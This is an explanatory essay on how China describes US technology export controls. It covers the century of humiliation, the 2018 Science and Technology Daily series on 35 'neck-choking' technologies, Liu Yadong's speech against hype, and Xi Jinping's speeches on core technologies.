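# "Neck-choking" technologies and the century of humiliation: how China describes US technology controls and reads American AI risk proposals

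## The century of humiliation and the lesson China drew about technology

"Neck-choking technology" (卡脖子技术, *kabozi jishu*) is the Chinese name for a technology that China has to import and that a foreign supplier or government could cut off. Other English translations are "chokepoint", "stranglehold" and "bottleneck". The phrase became common after 2018, when a state newspaper listed 35 such technologies and the United States barred a large Chinese telecoms company from buying American parts. Chinese leaders, ministries and newspapers have since used it, along with words such as "containment" and "suppression", to describe American controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them.

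Some of this language recalls the "century of humiliation", the Chinese name for the years from 1839 to 1949, when foreign powers defeated China in war, took territory and held legal privileges on Chinese soil. Foreign writers often use this memory to explain Chinese reactions to technology controls. Tiffert (2023), in *China's Lagging Techno-Nationalism*, writes that some in China compare that century with the way American power frustrates the country today, and that a "never again" mentality has grown more prominent under Xi Jinping, China's leader since 2012. He does not say there who these people are or how many there are, and a government can resent a trade restriction without such a history. How much the memory adds to that resentment matters beyond trade, because American proposals for reducing the dangers of advanced AI, such as slowing its development or tracking chips, reach the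 same officials and public.

### Defeats and treaties, 1839 to 1949

The Qing dynasty, which ruled China from 1644 to 1912, confined Western sea trade to the port of Guangzhou (Canton) and to licensed Chinese merchants. British traders paid for tea, silk and porcelain largely in silver until they built up a market for Indian opium. Opium imports rose from 4,500 chests in 1810 to 40,000 in 1838, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *The Opium Wars in China* (2019). In 1839 the imperial commissioner Lin Zexu confiscated and destroyed more than 20,000 chests, and Britain went to war. About 19,000 British soldiers defeated a Qing army of roughly 200,000. The British had longer-range rifles and steam-driven warships, such as the *Nemesis*, that could bring accurate guns far up a river. The foundation repeats an estimate that Chinese weapons were about 200 years behind.

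The Treaty of Nanjing ended the war in 1842. Under it and its supplements, China ceded Hong Kong and opened five "treaty ports" where British merchants could live and trade. British subjects there answered to British law, a privilege called extraterritoriality. A "most favoured nation" clause automatically gave Britain any rights that other countries later won. China also paid an indemnity, which included twelve million dollars for Britain's war expenses, according to the treaty text that Columbia University reproduces. Under the same text, British forces were to hold two islands until China had paid and opened the ports.

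The United States had not fought, but it gained much the same terms. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, the Treaty of Wangxia of July 1844 opened five Chinese ports to American merchants, gave American citizens legal protections and granted most-favoured-nation status. After a second war, from 1856 to 1860, Britain and France captured Beijing and forced open eleven more ports. Japan defeated China in 1895 and took Taiwan. Eleven foreign states, including the United States, signed the punitive Boxer Protocol of 1901. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and launched a full invasion in 1937, which lasted until its defeat in 1945. The United States had given up its extraterritorial rights in a January 1943 treaty with the Republic of China.

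Chinese politicians of the 1920s, especially Sun Yat-sen, made "unequal treaties" the common name for these agreements. Foreign powers had imposed them after a defeat or under threat of force, and almost all the obligations fell on China, which lost control over its tariffs, its ports and the law that applied to foreigners. Historians have never agreed on which treaties count. The end date of the century also varies slightly. Zheng Wang (2020), in *The Past's Transformative Power*, ends it in 1945 with the defeat of Japan. The more usual date is 1949, when the Communist Party founded the People's Republic, and that date gives the Party credit for ending it.

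### How China teaches the period

Under Mao Zedong, who led the People's Republic until 1976, the Party told this history mainly as a victory. In *National Humiliation, History Education, and the Politics of Historical Memory* (2008), Zheng Wang describes a "victor narrative" that blamed China's decline first on corrupt rulers at home and only then on foreign invasion. The political scientist William Callahan, whose research Wang draws on, found no record in the National Library of China of a new book about "national humiliation" published between 1947 and 1990. The theme had been common in textbooks of the early twentieth century, so its place in Chinese schools today is a fairly recent revival.

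The revival began after the Tiananmen protests of 1989. Days after the army crushed them, the leader Deng Xiaoping told army commanders that the Party's biggest mistake of the decade was in education, where it had said too little about "what China was like in the old days". In March 1991 his successor Jiang Zemin wrote to the education minister asking for lessons in modern history from kindergarten to university. That August, two official documents turned his request into a national Patriotic Education Campaign.

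Within a year, new textbooks published in 1992 replaced class struggle with foreign aggression as their main theme. The old books had cast the Qing general Zuo Zongtang as a villain for helping to put down the Taiping Rebellion, a vast uprising of the 1850s and 1860s. The new ones made him a hero for fighting off Russia in Xinjiang. Modern Chinese history became a compulsory high-school course of 99 hours. It also became part of the politics paper that science and engineering applicants took in the university entrance exam, so they had to learn it too.

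In 1995 the government extended patriotic education beyond the classroom by naming 100 national "demonstration bases". By Zheng Wang's count, 40 of them commemorate wars or conflicts with foreign countries and 24 commemorate the civil war between the Communists and the Nationalists. The Party later promoted such places as holiday destinations under the name "red tourism". More than 400 million people visited red tourism sites between 2004 and 2007, according to *Chinese Exceptionalism* (Fredman 2012), which takes the figure from the book in which Wang extended his argument.

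Wang's explanation is that faith in communism had collapsed and the Party needed another claim to rule. It presented itself as the force that had ended the humiliation, so it could not be seen to allow a new one. Fredman, a historian who reviewed the book, admires it but has a reservation. Wang argues that historical memory dominates the way Chinese officialdom works, and Fredman thinks he proves this for only two cases: the NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and the collision of an American spy plane with a Chinese fighter in 2001. Both were sudden, and Chinese citizens died in both. Licensing rules for chipmaking machines are technical, work slowly and kill no one, so historical memory may not shape China's response to them in the same way.

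*Key Themes in Sino-American History*, an article from the US Army War College's press, identifies three historical themes that Chinese statements about the United States frequently invoke: trade, discriminatory policies such as the American laws that once excluded Chinese immigrants, and Taiwan. Technology is not listed as a theme of its own, which is a further reason for caution. A slogan connects it to this history instead.

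### "The backward will be beaten"

The slogan 落后就要挨打 (*luohou jiuyao aida*) means "the backward will be beaten". Yi Wang (2020), who studies how the slogan became established in *'The Backward Will Be Beaten'*, calls it the most significant lesson in China's commemoration of the century of humiliation. The lesson is that China suffered because its economy, armed forces and technology were behind. Yi Wang connects it to a view of national security as a competition between states.

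The idea is usually attributed to Joseph Stalin. In February 1931 he spoke to Soviet industrial managers, some of whom wanted to slow the pace of forced industrialisation. In the speech, published as *On the Industrialization of Russia*, he insisted that the pace must increase. He listed the foreign conquerors who he said had beaten old Russia because it was backward, and he called beating the weak the jungle law of capitalism. He said Russia had been backward in its military, culture, politics, industry and agriculture.

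The Chinese lesson, as Yi Wang sums it up, is narrower because it leaves out political backwardness. Some Chinese critics have argued for including it, among them the historian Zhu Weizheng, who argued that the late Qing fell to foreign powers chiefly because its political order was backward. The official lesson is the dominant reading in China, but Yi Wang also records intellectuals and internet users who dispute it.

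The reasoning behind the slogan is that strong states attack weak ones when they can do so easily, regardless of who is in the right, and that China was weak because it lacked machines that others had. On this view, a technological lag threatens the nation's existence as well as its income, so catching up is a form of defence. Anyone who accepts this reasoning will readily go beyond the slogan and conclude that a foreign government that tries to keep China behind is preparing the conditions for an attack, whatever reason it gives.

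The slogan places the cause of defeat, and so the remedy, inside China. While the textbooks of the 1990s dwell on what foreigners did, the slogan reproaches the Chinese for letting them do it. In an interview for the Asia Society, the artist Cai Guo-Qiang remembered seeing it posted everywhere and took it as an official admission that the country was behind, meant to wake people up. The slogan has also long served to justify spending. By 2008, as Zheng Wang noted, the Party had invoked it for its arms development, its nuclear programme and its crewed space flights.

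The China Story's *Semiconductors, Supply Chains, and the Fate of Taiwan* describes recent party histories that link China's defeats to missed industrial revolutions. In these accounts, the Qing lost the Opium Wars because it had missed the first Industrial Revolution. It then failed at reform, missed the second, and lost Taiwan to a Japan that had adopted Western technology. The Party now sees another revolution under way, in fields that include information technology and biotechnology, and describes the chance to join it as fleeting.

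On 9 June 2014, Xi Jinping told the country's leading scientists and engineers that backwardness in science and technology was one of the root causes of China's weakness and exposure to attack in modern times. He also remarked on the year, which was a *jiawu* year in the traditional sixty-year calendar, like 1894, the first year of the war in which China lost Taiwan. The state news agency Xinhua ran its report under a headline about keeping key technology in China's own hands.

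The speech came four years before Washington cut off the telecoms company ZTE and five before it put Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment, on a trade blacklist. Xi therefore could not have been reacting to those measures when he linked old defeats to dependence on foreign technology. The China Story traces the modern drive for self-sufficiency back further, to a state science plan of 2006, and the unease about relying on American technology to the early Cold War. The leadership was already teaching this lesson when the American measures supplied an adversary for it.

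### Export controls, and an earlier embargo

An export control is a government rule that bans the sale of listed goods, software or know-how to foreign buyers, or requires a licence to sell them. Some rules apply to a product, such as any chip above a certain performance, and others to a buyer. The US Commerce Department keeps an "Entity List" of companies, institutes and individuals, and suppliers need a licence to sell them American products or technology, which the department may refuse to grant. The legal basis for US controls is a 2018 act of Congress that gives the president broad powers with no expiry date.

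These rules can also apply outside the United States, which matters because most advanced chips come from Asia. Under the "foreign direct product rule", an article made abroad can need an American licence if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. For example, HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design subsidiary, designed chips in China and had them made by TSMC, a manufacturer in Taiwan. Neither company is American, but the rule could restrict what TSMC made for HiSilicon because TSMC relied on American technology. The United States dominates chip-design software and several kinds of chipmaking equipment, so few advanced factories anywhere are outside the rule's potential reach. Chinese officials call this kind of control over foreign companies "long-arm jurisdiction".

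For a Chinese speaker who wants to connect chip controls with the century of humiliation, the slogan about backwardness is a better link than the treaties. Extraterritoriality and the product rule both apply one state's law outside its own territory, but extraterritoriality exempted foreigners in China from Chinese courts, whereas the product rule governs what companies outside the United States may sell. Export controls also take no land or indemnity from China and do not require it to sign anything. The present complaint is that the United States refuses to trade, whereas in 1842 Britain forced China to.

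China has also faced a technology embargo within living memory. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), an informal body that met in Paris to agree on what its members would not sell to the Soviet bloc. A related body, ChinCom, did the same for China. Their lists covered goods with both civilian and military uses, including computers, telecoms systems and metalworking machinery. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, concludes that CoCom probably slowed the Soviet Union but did not keep key technologies out of its hands. CoCom's members dissolved it in 1994. The looser Wassenaar Arrangement, formed in 1996, names no target country and leaves each member to decide on its own exports. The current controls on China are therefore largely Washington's own, and it brings in allies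 through negotiation or the product rule.

China remembers those years as a time of success, and this memory competes with the story of humiliation. The country tested an atomic bomb in 1964, after its break with Moscow, and put a satellite into orbit in 1970. Leaders, state media and scientists cite this programme, "Two Bombs, One Satellite" (两弹一星), as proof that China can make decisive breakthroughs when others shut it out. That message suits a government that wants to motivate its engineers. In January 2021 the computer scientist Li Guojie called lithography machines (which print circuits onto silicon), etching technology and design software the "Two Bombs One Satellite project for the new era", in The China Story's translation.

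### How much weight a Chinese source carries

Chinese statements about American policy come from speakers of different standing, but English-language reports often run them together as "China says". The top leader's speeches carry the most weight because party departments and ministries turn them into instructions. According to Zheng Wang, after the leader gives a speech or writes a letter, these bodies draft a "notice", "outline" or "proposal". Despite their modest titles, these documents bind officials at least as firmly as laws do, and party members, state employees and soldiers have to study them. Jiang's letter of March 1991 had become national policy by August. A phrase is therefore official only if it has appeared in Xi's speeches or a party document.

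Spokespeople for the foreign and commerce ministries come next. They give the government's current position, mostly in set phrases and partly for a foreign audience, so a change in wording is more informative than how harsh the wording is. *People's Daily* is the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee, and its commentaries on foreign affairs, some of them published under collective pen names, are a fair guide to the approved argument. Newspapers that belong to a single ministry or agency, such as the one that ran the 2018 series on 35 technologies, have narrower authority.

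*Global Times* is a tabloid from the *People's Daily* group, with Chinese and English editions. It is often quoted abroad because it is blunt, and its editorials often go further than any ministry would. Its articles show what the Party is content to let a nationalist paper print, which is weaker evidence than a statement of policy. Scholars at Chinese universities and think tanks may be repeating the official line, testing an idea or actually disagreeing, and a single quotation is rarely enough to tell which.

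Online comment is the weakest evidence of policy, and it is also poor evidence of opinion, because censors and platforms decide what stays up. Editors work under similar limits. Fredman recounts that in 2006 the authorities closed *Bingdian*, a weekly supplement of the national *China Youth Daily*, after it ran an article criticising a school history textbook for one-sided accounts and blind nationalism. Officials removed the editors and forbade other Chinese media to report the closure. The absence of published dissent about the century of humiliation may therefore reflect either agreement or editors' fear of similar punishment.

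## April to July 2018: the newspaper series on 35 "neck-choking" technologies

On 16 April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American companies from selling parts, goods, software or technology to the telecoms company ZTE for seven years, saying ZTE had broken American restrictions on supplying US technology to Iran. The loss of chips hurt ZTE most. On 20 April its chairman, Yin Yimin, warned that the order could send the company straight into "shock" and directly harm its 80,000 employees and its customers around the world. Wang and Li (2018), who reported the warning in *China Youth Daily*, also cited customs figures showing that in 2017 China imported about $260 billion worth of integrated circuits, more than it spent on foreign oil, and exported $66.9 billion worth.

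Three days after the order, *Science and Technology Daily* (科技日报) began a series on technologies that Chinese industry needed but could not make to the required standard. The Ministry of Science and Technology supervises the paper, which comes out on weekdays. The 35 articles ran from 19 April to 3 July, and most started on the front page. The first was about the machines that print chips. It drew on an interview with the head of a Shanghai manufacturer, so the reporter may have started work on it before the order. The second was explicitly about ZTE.

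Few people outside China noticed the series until the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published a study of it. The study lists some causes of dependence that its American readers might not have expected, such as Chinese companies that preferred foreign parts and Chinese laboratories whose inventions never reached the market. The series was mostly self-criticism. After describing foreign dominance in detail, its reporters mostly asked what Chinese firms, scientists and officials had done wrong.

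People usually cite a later digest of the series, which has one paragraph for each technology and appeared on the website of China's education ministry on 24 September 2020. CSET's *35 Key "Stranglehold" Technologies* (2021) is a translation of that digest. An appendix to the CSET study, *Key Details of the 35 "Chokepoint" Technologies*, draws on the original articles and lists the suppliers, the people the reporters quoted, the difficulties and the proposed remedies.

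### What 卡脖子 means

*Bozi* (脖子) means "neck", and the verb 卡 means to jam, wedge or clamp. Either a fishbone or a hand can do that to a throat, so the phrase 卡脖子 leaves some doubt about whether anyone is doing the choking. In April 2018, *China Youth Daily* used an unambiguous variant, 掐脖子, whose verb means to pinch or throttle with the fingers.

The series uses both images, someone gripping the throat and an object stuck in it. The Japanese company Canon Tokki "holds the industry by the throat", according to the article on its display-making machines. The Chinese headline about hydraulic pumps refers to a thorn stuck in the throat of Chinese manufacturing, which the CSET appendix translates as "a thorn in the side". In the article on rocket steel, an academic described China as being in a chokehold because foreign steelmakers do not publish their recipes.

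"Bottleneck" is the mildest English translation, because a bottleneck slows things down without anyone necessarily being responsible. The China Project's *China should stop exaggerating its technological advancements, says state-owned newspaper editor* translates the first article's headline as "What's causing our bottleneck". Chinese has a separate word for bottleneck, 瓶颈, so this translation merges two expressions that Chinese writers can keep apart.

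Naughton, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Decoding China's Technology and Industrial Policy*, call "chokepoint" the more colourful alternative. The word usually describes a strait or mountain pass that an enemy could close. It keeps the idea that somebody could cut off the supply, but without the image of a neck it loses the physical alarm of the Chinese. "Stranglehold" restores that image but implies that someone is already squeezing, whereas in 2018 foreign companies were still selling China most of the things on the list, often at a good profit. "Chokehold", which the newsletter The Asymmetric offers as an alternative, has the same drawback.

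Naughton and his co-authors define these technologies as those for which a halt in foreign supplies would cause serious disruption, whatever the motive for the halt. The newspaper used the phrase in a similar way. Readers in the week of the ZTE order would easily have thought of the United States, but the phrase itself implies only that someone could cut off supplies. It can also describe problems within China. In 2019 Gao Fu, the head of China's disease-control centre, gave an interview to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' journal. Zhao (2019) wrote it up as *高福：释放创造力 解决“卡脖子”与“卡脑子”问题*, which pairs "neck-choking" with "brain-choking" (卡脑子) and calls for releasing creativity.

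### What was on the list

Five of the 35 entries cover chips and chipmaking: the chips themselves, photolithography machines, photoresists, design software and ultra-precise polishing. Five more are electronic parts, materials or equipment. Two of these, radio-frequency components and high-grade capacitors and resistors, go into phones. The other three are for making screens: vacuum evaporators, a material for transparent conducting films, and microspheres, tiny beads that hold two sheets of glass apart. Four entries are other kinds of software: operating systems, database systems, aircraft design programs and the algorithms that control industrial robots.

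Four entries concern aviation: engine housings, airworthiness standards, the epoxy in carbon fibre and the steel in landing gear. Two more are special steels, one for bearings and one for rocket engines. The list also includes two types of electron microscope, detectors for medical scanners, touch sensors for robots, and reagents for iCLIP, a laboratory method that maps where proteins bind to RNA. The other ten entries are mostly heavy machinery and vehicle parts, such as gas turbines, the main bearings of tunnel-boring machines, and battery separators. Two of these ten are for underwater work.

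Some of the technologies in the series were not things a foreign government could embargo. Chinese engineers already had airworthiness rules much like the American ones, but too few Chinese-designed engines were in service to back the rules with evidence, so other countries did not recognise Chinese certificates. The iCLIP method is openly published in journals, but few Chinese laboratories had mastered it.

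The suppliers named in *Key Details of the 35 "Chokepoint" Technologies* fall into these groups, with Britain and Switzerland counted as Europe:

| Home of the named suppliers | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| United States only | 4 | Operating systems, database systems |
| United States and Europe | 9 | Chips, chip design software |
| United States and Japan (one also South Korea) | 6 | Touch sensors, precision polishing |
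| United States, Japan and Europe | 5 | Heavy gas turbines, landing-gear steel |
| Japan only | 4 | Vacuum evaporators, photoresists |
| Europe only | 3 | Tunnel-boring bearings, rail-milling cutters |
| Japan and Europe | 2 | Photolithography machines, robot algorithms |
| Japan and Taiwan | 1 | Capacitors and resistors |
| None named | 1 | Rocket-engine steel |

American suppliers appear in 24 entries, European ones in 19 and Japanese ones in 18. Ten entries name foreign suppliers but no American one, and only four name American suppliers alone. The count gives a supplier with a small share the same weight as a dominant one. For lidar, the laser sensor in self-driving cars, it includes a German company although the American firm Velodyne had over 80 per cent of the market. It also leaves out US power to restrict foreign suppliers through the foreign direct product rule. Still, although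 the series began just after the United States had cut off a Chinese company, it opened with a machine that China would have to buy from the Netherlands or Japan.

### Five entries in detail

A photolithography machine prints circuit patterns with light, and its precision limits how fine they can be. The best Chinese machine at an exhibition of achievements from the 2011–2015 plan worked at 90 nanometres (billionths of a metre), the level of a Pentium 4 processor of 2004. Foreign machines had reached a dozen or so nanometres. Much of the difficulty is in moving two tables, one carrying the pattern and the other the surface that receives it. They must accelerate like a missile while staying aligned to within two nanometres. ASML, the Dutch market leader, gets its lenses from Zeiss in Germany, which had spent decades learning to make them.

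The government set up Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment in 2002 to fill the gap. Its general manager, He Rongming, told the newspaper that its best machine had 13 subsystems, 30,000 mechanical parts and more than 200 sensors, all of which had to be stable. When he visited Germany, an engineer told him that his company could not build a top machine even with a full set of drawings. According to the original page of Science and Technology Daily (2018), he understood the remark only some years later. He had come to see training people as the company's main work, and he thought it required a horizon of 50 or 100 years rather than a few months.

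The article on chips began with ZTE, which relied completely on foreign suppliers for the high-speed chips in its optical equipment. The most advanced chips mass-produced abroad were 10-nanometre, while China's were 28-nanometre, two generations behind. The 2020 digest also repeats a report that the Chinese-made share was zero in many fields, including computer systems and memory. The zero must be a rounded figure, because one interviewee in the original article praised Loongson, a Chinese processor that had matched an old Intel model by 2014.

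The interviewees disagreed about how to close the gap. The computer scientist Li Guojie said money alone would not be enough. He complained that the government had considered buying Chinese chips for its own use and then wavered, and he asked how chips could improve if nobody used them. Hu Weiwu, who was responsible for Loongson, was more confident. He thought China could have coped with the ZTE embargo if it had come in 2023, and that the country would have a competitive chip industry as early as 2025.

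A vacuum evaporator deposits the light-emitting material on an OLED screen, the type used in expensive phones. Canon Tokki of Japan could keep errors within five microns (thousandths of a millimetre), which no competitor matched. It made between a handful and a dozen or so top machines a year and charged over $100 million for each, so a buyer with the money might still not get one. BOE, a large Chinese screen maker, managed to buy one, which let it start mass production of flexible screens early. The obstacle in this case was a waiting list, and the article mentions no government ban on the sale.

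Chip design software, known as electronic design automation or EDA, lays out circuits too large for people to draw. Cadence, Synopsys and Mentor earned 70 per cent of the world's revenue from it in 2018. Xia Gang, the chief engineer of an information-security institute, said that Chinese programs worked well enough for analogue and custom circuits but could not handle the largest digital ones. Because the programs had fewer users, their makers received fewer fault reports and fell further behind. Xia thought a short ban would not help domestic suppliers, because Chinese users would find pirated copies and wait for it to end. He thought an embargo lasting decades would force China to become self-reliant.

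Photoresists are light-sensitive coatings used to transfer patterns when making chips and screens. The headline concerns semiconductors, but the digest's evidence is mainly about screens. China imported almost all the photoresist for its liquid-crystal displays, and four Japanese companies dominated the technology. BOE had set up 17 display plants, 16 of them running, but still imported the photoresist for its best panels. A Chinese photoresist maker told the paper that its biggest problem was raw materials such as colour pastes, for which it also depended on Japan.

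### Why the reporters thought China was dependent

Chinese customers often did not want Chinese products. An oil company told a manufacturer of underwater connectors that oil companies would not dare to use domestic ones, because a failure on the seabed would cost a fortune. Banks, telecoms companies and electricity suppliers would not consider Chinese database systems. Some robotics companies bought second-hand foreign robots and paid a large fee to restart them rather than buy new Chinese machines.

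These buyers had reasons to prefer foreign parts. Chinese high-pressure pumps failed after one or two months, while foreign ones lasted one or two years. A tunnel-boring machine is almost impossible to repair underground if its main bearing breaks, so its builder buys a German or Swedish bearing. Each decision made sense for the company that made it, but together these decisions deprived Chinese suppliers of the customers and practical experience they needed to improve. CSET concludes from this that Chinese companies, including state-owned ones, often put their brands and profits ahead of Beijing's industrial policy.

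Other articles describe research that did not lead to a product. China was at the forefront of work on transmission electron microscopes in the 1960s and 1970s and put one on a postage stamp in 1979, but by 2018 no Chinese company made them. Work on aircraft design software began in the 1980s both in China and abroad, but in China only the institute that wrote a program could understand it, and nobody improved the interface. Yao Weixing, an aircraft designer, blamed universities' annual staff assessments, which discourage projects that take several years. Some Chinese laboratory results on fuel cells had reached international standards, but there were no production lines to use them.

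Some of the weakness lay in basic science. A biotechnology manager said China had "downplayed" basic research for years. In the 1980s Chinese metallurgists enthusiastically added rare earths to steel, which sometimes improved it and sometimes spoiled it. A manager in the diesel industry said Chinese companies put less than a tenth as much time and effort into research as their foreign rivals did. The article on rocket steel criticised Chinese factories for lacking rigour and accepting levels of impurity that foreign makers would reject.

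Many of the people who gave these diagnoses ran companies or laboratories that competed with the imports, and they asked for subsidies, government purchases, tax-funded projects or protected markets. A manager who said that customers distrusted domestic products was also giving the state a reason to make those customers buy them. Wanting state support could have led these people to exaggerate customers' prejudice, but it is less likely to have led them to invent failure rates for their own products.

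### Did the articles mention humiliation or foreign malice?

Neither CSET's account of the 35 articles nor the 2020 digest mentions the century of humiliation, the Opium Wars, the unequal treaties or the slogan that the backward will be beaten. Both are condensed, so they could have omitted a passing allusion in one of the original articles, but probably not a recurring theme.

The series does complain about foreigners, but mostly about companies that drove hard bargains. Prices of display materials fell 90 per cent from their peak, and the newspaper blamed "foreign monopolies" for ruining small Chinese producers. Foreign robot makers tried to push down the price of a component once a Chinese company had learned to make it. General Electric, Mitsubishi, Siemens and Ansaldo sold gas turbines to China but refused to share the design technology. The supposed motive in these cases is profit or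 the protection of trade secrets, and the companies come from several countries.

The articles present governments as more threatening, though mainly as a future possibility. The reporters called the ZTE order a "heavy fist" and imagined embargoes on underwater connectors and fuel-cell materials. The article on aviation software calls the danger a "skull-squeezing curse", after the spell in a classic Chinese novel that tightens a metal band around the Monkey King's head. Several articles use an older official phrase, "controlled by others", which appeared in a 2016 national innovation strategy. These passages express vulnerability, and some assume that a supplier might turn hostile, but none connects the danger to what foreign powers did before 1949.

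The newspaper did print such material. On 19 April, the page with the second half of the lithography article also carried a column on Gu Zhenghong, a Communist worker whom a Japanese manager shot at a Shanghai cotton mill in 1925. A report on the same page, about a new photoresist production line, accused Europe, the United States and Japan of long-standing "monopoly and blockade" (垄断与封锁) in microelectronics. Its reporter, Guo Guozhong, also wrote the series' photoresist article six weeks later and quoted the same company chairman and the same university dean. The April report announced a Chinese breakthrough, and foreign blockade made the success look larger. The later article was about why China was still behind, which it attributed, in CSET's account, to a late start, missing formulas and a lack of raw materials at home.

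The 2020 digest differs slightly in emphasis from the original articles because it leaves out most of the interviewees. Its paragraph on underwater connectors mentions the foreign monopoly and the possible embargo but omits the Chinese oil company that would not buy Chinese connectors. The entry on lithography does not mention He Rongming. Some self-criticism remains, including the banks' distrust of Chinese databases and the carelessness of steelmakers, but the digest gives more weight to foreign control and less to Chinese causes than the originals do. It also makes at least one error, placing all three makers of transmission electron microscopes in Japan, although one of them, FEI, belongs to an American company.

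Li Guojie did write about foreign hostility in a separate essay that summer, saying that the United States was using Cold War methods to contain the rise of Chinese high technology (Li, 2018). He hoped that the ZTE affair would make scientists "sleep on brushwood and taste gall" (卧薪尝胆), an idiom about an ancient king who endured defeat and captivity and prepared for years to take revenge. The humiliation it recalls dates from the fifth century BC, and Chinese speakers often use the idiom simply to mean working hard towards a goal. Li's practical advice was mild. He thought it neither possible nor necessary to replace all imported chips, and he wanted planners to identify which ones could really choke the country.

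### Liu Yadong's speech and the replies

On 21 June, the day the 29th article appeared, the newspaper's editor-in-chief, Liu Yadong, gave a speech in Beijing that became better known than the series. He said that the large technological gap between China and the developed West should be common knowledge and was not itself the problem. He objected to people who hyped Chinese achievements until they had "fooled the leadership, the public and even themselves" (as translated in Leng, *China must stop fooling itself it is a world leader in science*).

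The state news agency Xinhua had given Liu an example of exaggeration by promoting high-speed rail, electronic payment, bike sharing and online shopping as China's "four new great inventions", although none of them originated there. Liu said that China was building its house on other people's foundations. It was celebrating a large airliner half a century after others had flown them, and was still working towards a crewed Moon landing, which the Americans had achieved in 1969. He called impatience and boasting an epidemic among Chinese scientists. He argued that exaggeration also did harm abroad because it fed talk of a "China threat".

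Liu also attacked the idea of "overtaking on the bend", the hope that a latecomer can pass the leaders by moving to a new technology before they do. He called it a false proposition that had become an excuse for shortcuts. His own newspaper was less opposed to the idea. Its lidar article recommended solid-state sensors, where Chinese companies could start level with foreign ones, and its article on medical scanners, published four days after the speech, passed on similar advice to specialise in molecular imaging.

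The speech won wide support online and also started what China Policy's *Don't believe the hype* describes as a fierce debate between patriots and rationalists. On 24 June an editorial in the nationalist *Global Times*, *科技日报总编强调中美巨大差距刍议* (2018), took Liu's side, with reservations. It says that national pride had given way online to a feeling that China was no good at anything, and attributes the change to the trade war and above all to the ZTE order, which it likens to a single sword-stroke to the throat. It welcomes the correction but, while Liu had concentrated on the gap with the US, it insists both that China had advanced fast enough to alarm the West and that closing the remaining gap would take more than one generation.

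Foreign specialists disagreed about how spontaneous all this was. David Bandurski of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, told the magazine *Chemistry World* that Liu was reflecting a change already under way in the propaganda system, as the trade conflict made boasting damaging. Frithjof Arp, a business professor at Nottingham University's campus in Zhejiang, says in Chemistry World's *Policy change looks to move away from scientific hype* that the speech was most likely part of an official effort to look humble and distract attention from the knowledge that China was extracting abroad. Bandurski's view has some support from The China Project, which says the government had reportedly told local media to play down "Made in China 2025", its plan for industrial modernisation.

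A wish to calm Washington could explain the timing and publicity of the speech, but it explains much less about the series. The series ran in Chinese in a specialist newspaper and covered details, such as the purity of landing-gear steel, that would do little to impress foreigners. The articles also contained plenty that could worry a foreign government, including plans to replace imports and an admission that most Chinese tanks used imported pumps.

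Official support for modesty had limits. *People's Daily* ran online commentaries against boasting soon after Liu's speech, but in August its print edition rejected the charge that Chinese overconfidence had provoked the trade war. Its commentator wrote that an elephant cannot hide behind a small tree. According to the South China Morning Post's *A century on, China still lacks the drive for scientific truth* (2018), *People's Daily* then endorsed an essay by Yuan Lanfeng, a researcher at the University of Science and Technology of China, who criticised both the hype and the people who dismissed every Chinese achievement as fake.

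That month, Liu told a forum in Beijing that China had lacked a scientific spirit in 1919 and would still lack it in 2019. He chose 1919 as the year of the May Fourth Movement, which began with student protests against the government's weakness in negotiating the Treaty of Versailles and falls within the century of humiliation. Liu connected the lack of scientific spirit with academic fraud, arrogance and weak basic research in contemporary China.

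## 2018 to 2021: how the newspaper's phrase became official vocabulary

The phrase used by Liu Yadong's newspaper appeared in a government document before he gave his Beijing speech. On 16 May 2018, while the series was still running, the Communist Party group that leads the Ministry of Science and Technology told officials to sort out "chokepoint" technologies in key areas. *Driven to Self-Reliance* (Tan, Dallas and colleagues, 2025), a study of Chinese newspapers and policy documents, quotes the instruction. The ministry may have borrowed the phrase from the newspaper. However, *People's Daily* had also written in April about the fear of being "choked" over chips and operating systems, so the series probably popularised an expression that was already in use.

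The ministry also complained in its instruction that critical technologies were "subject to the control of others". That wording was older, and for some years the two phrases appeared side by side.

### The older phrases

The Center for Strategic Translation's *Safeguard Technological Security* (2025), a translated chapter of a party handbook with a glossary, traces the term "key core technologies" (关键核心技术) to the mid-2010s. The term refers to technologies that give the country controlling them a strategic advantage, and leaders mostly use it for those that Chinese companies cannot make without foreign help. The idea is older than the term. In a 2006 science plan, the State Council, China's cabinet, warned that "real core technologies cannot be bought" in fields vital to the economy and national security. Planners then still expected Chinese companies to learn these technologies by joining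 the world economy.

In its 2016 innovation strategy, the State Council wrote that certain key core technologies were "under others' control" (受制于人). In the same passage, it placed some Chinese industries at the middle and low end of global production and acknowledged that developed countries had a clear lead. It did not name the "others" or accuse them of anything. High-end chips and chipmaking equipment were among ten fields in which the government wanted results by 2020.

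Xi had been giving scientists the historical lesson separately. He visited the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's main state research organisation, on 17 July 2013. Its president, Bai Chunli, told the party newspaper *Study Times* that Xi had warned that "the backward will be beaten", and that even a rich country would be beaten if it was backward. Xi also said that Chinese science was failing to meet the country's needs in its standard, organisation, distribution and people. He made a similar historical point in June 2014. In both years he used history to explain why science mattered in general, and he wanted China to correct its own faults.

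### Xi's speeches of April and May 2018

Xi spoke about core technologies on 20 April 2018, four days after the United States embargoed ZTE, at a national conference on cybersecurity and information technology. All seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest body, attended. He called core technologies "important instruments of the state" (国之重器), according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Puts ‘Indigenous Innovation’ and ‘Core Technologies’ at the Center*. On a tour of semiconductor and optical-fibre companies in Wuhan soon afterwards, he called for self-reliance and praised what China had achieved in industrial isolation during the Cold War, when it was under an earlier embargo.

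On 28 May Xi explained the problem to scientists and engineers in much more detail, in a speech that the Party's theoretical journal published only in March 2021. In DigiChina's translation, *Strive to Become the World's Primary Center for Science* (Xi, 2021) says experience had repeatedly taught China that core technologies may be unavailable when it needs them and that it cannot always buy them. The Chinese phrase, 要不来、买不来、讨不来, means roughly that nobody can get them by asking, buying or begging. Xi concluded that China could guarantee its economic and military security only by controlling these technologies itself.

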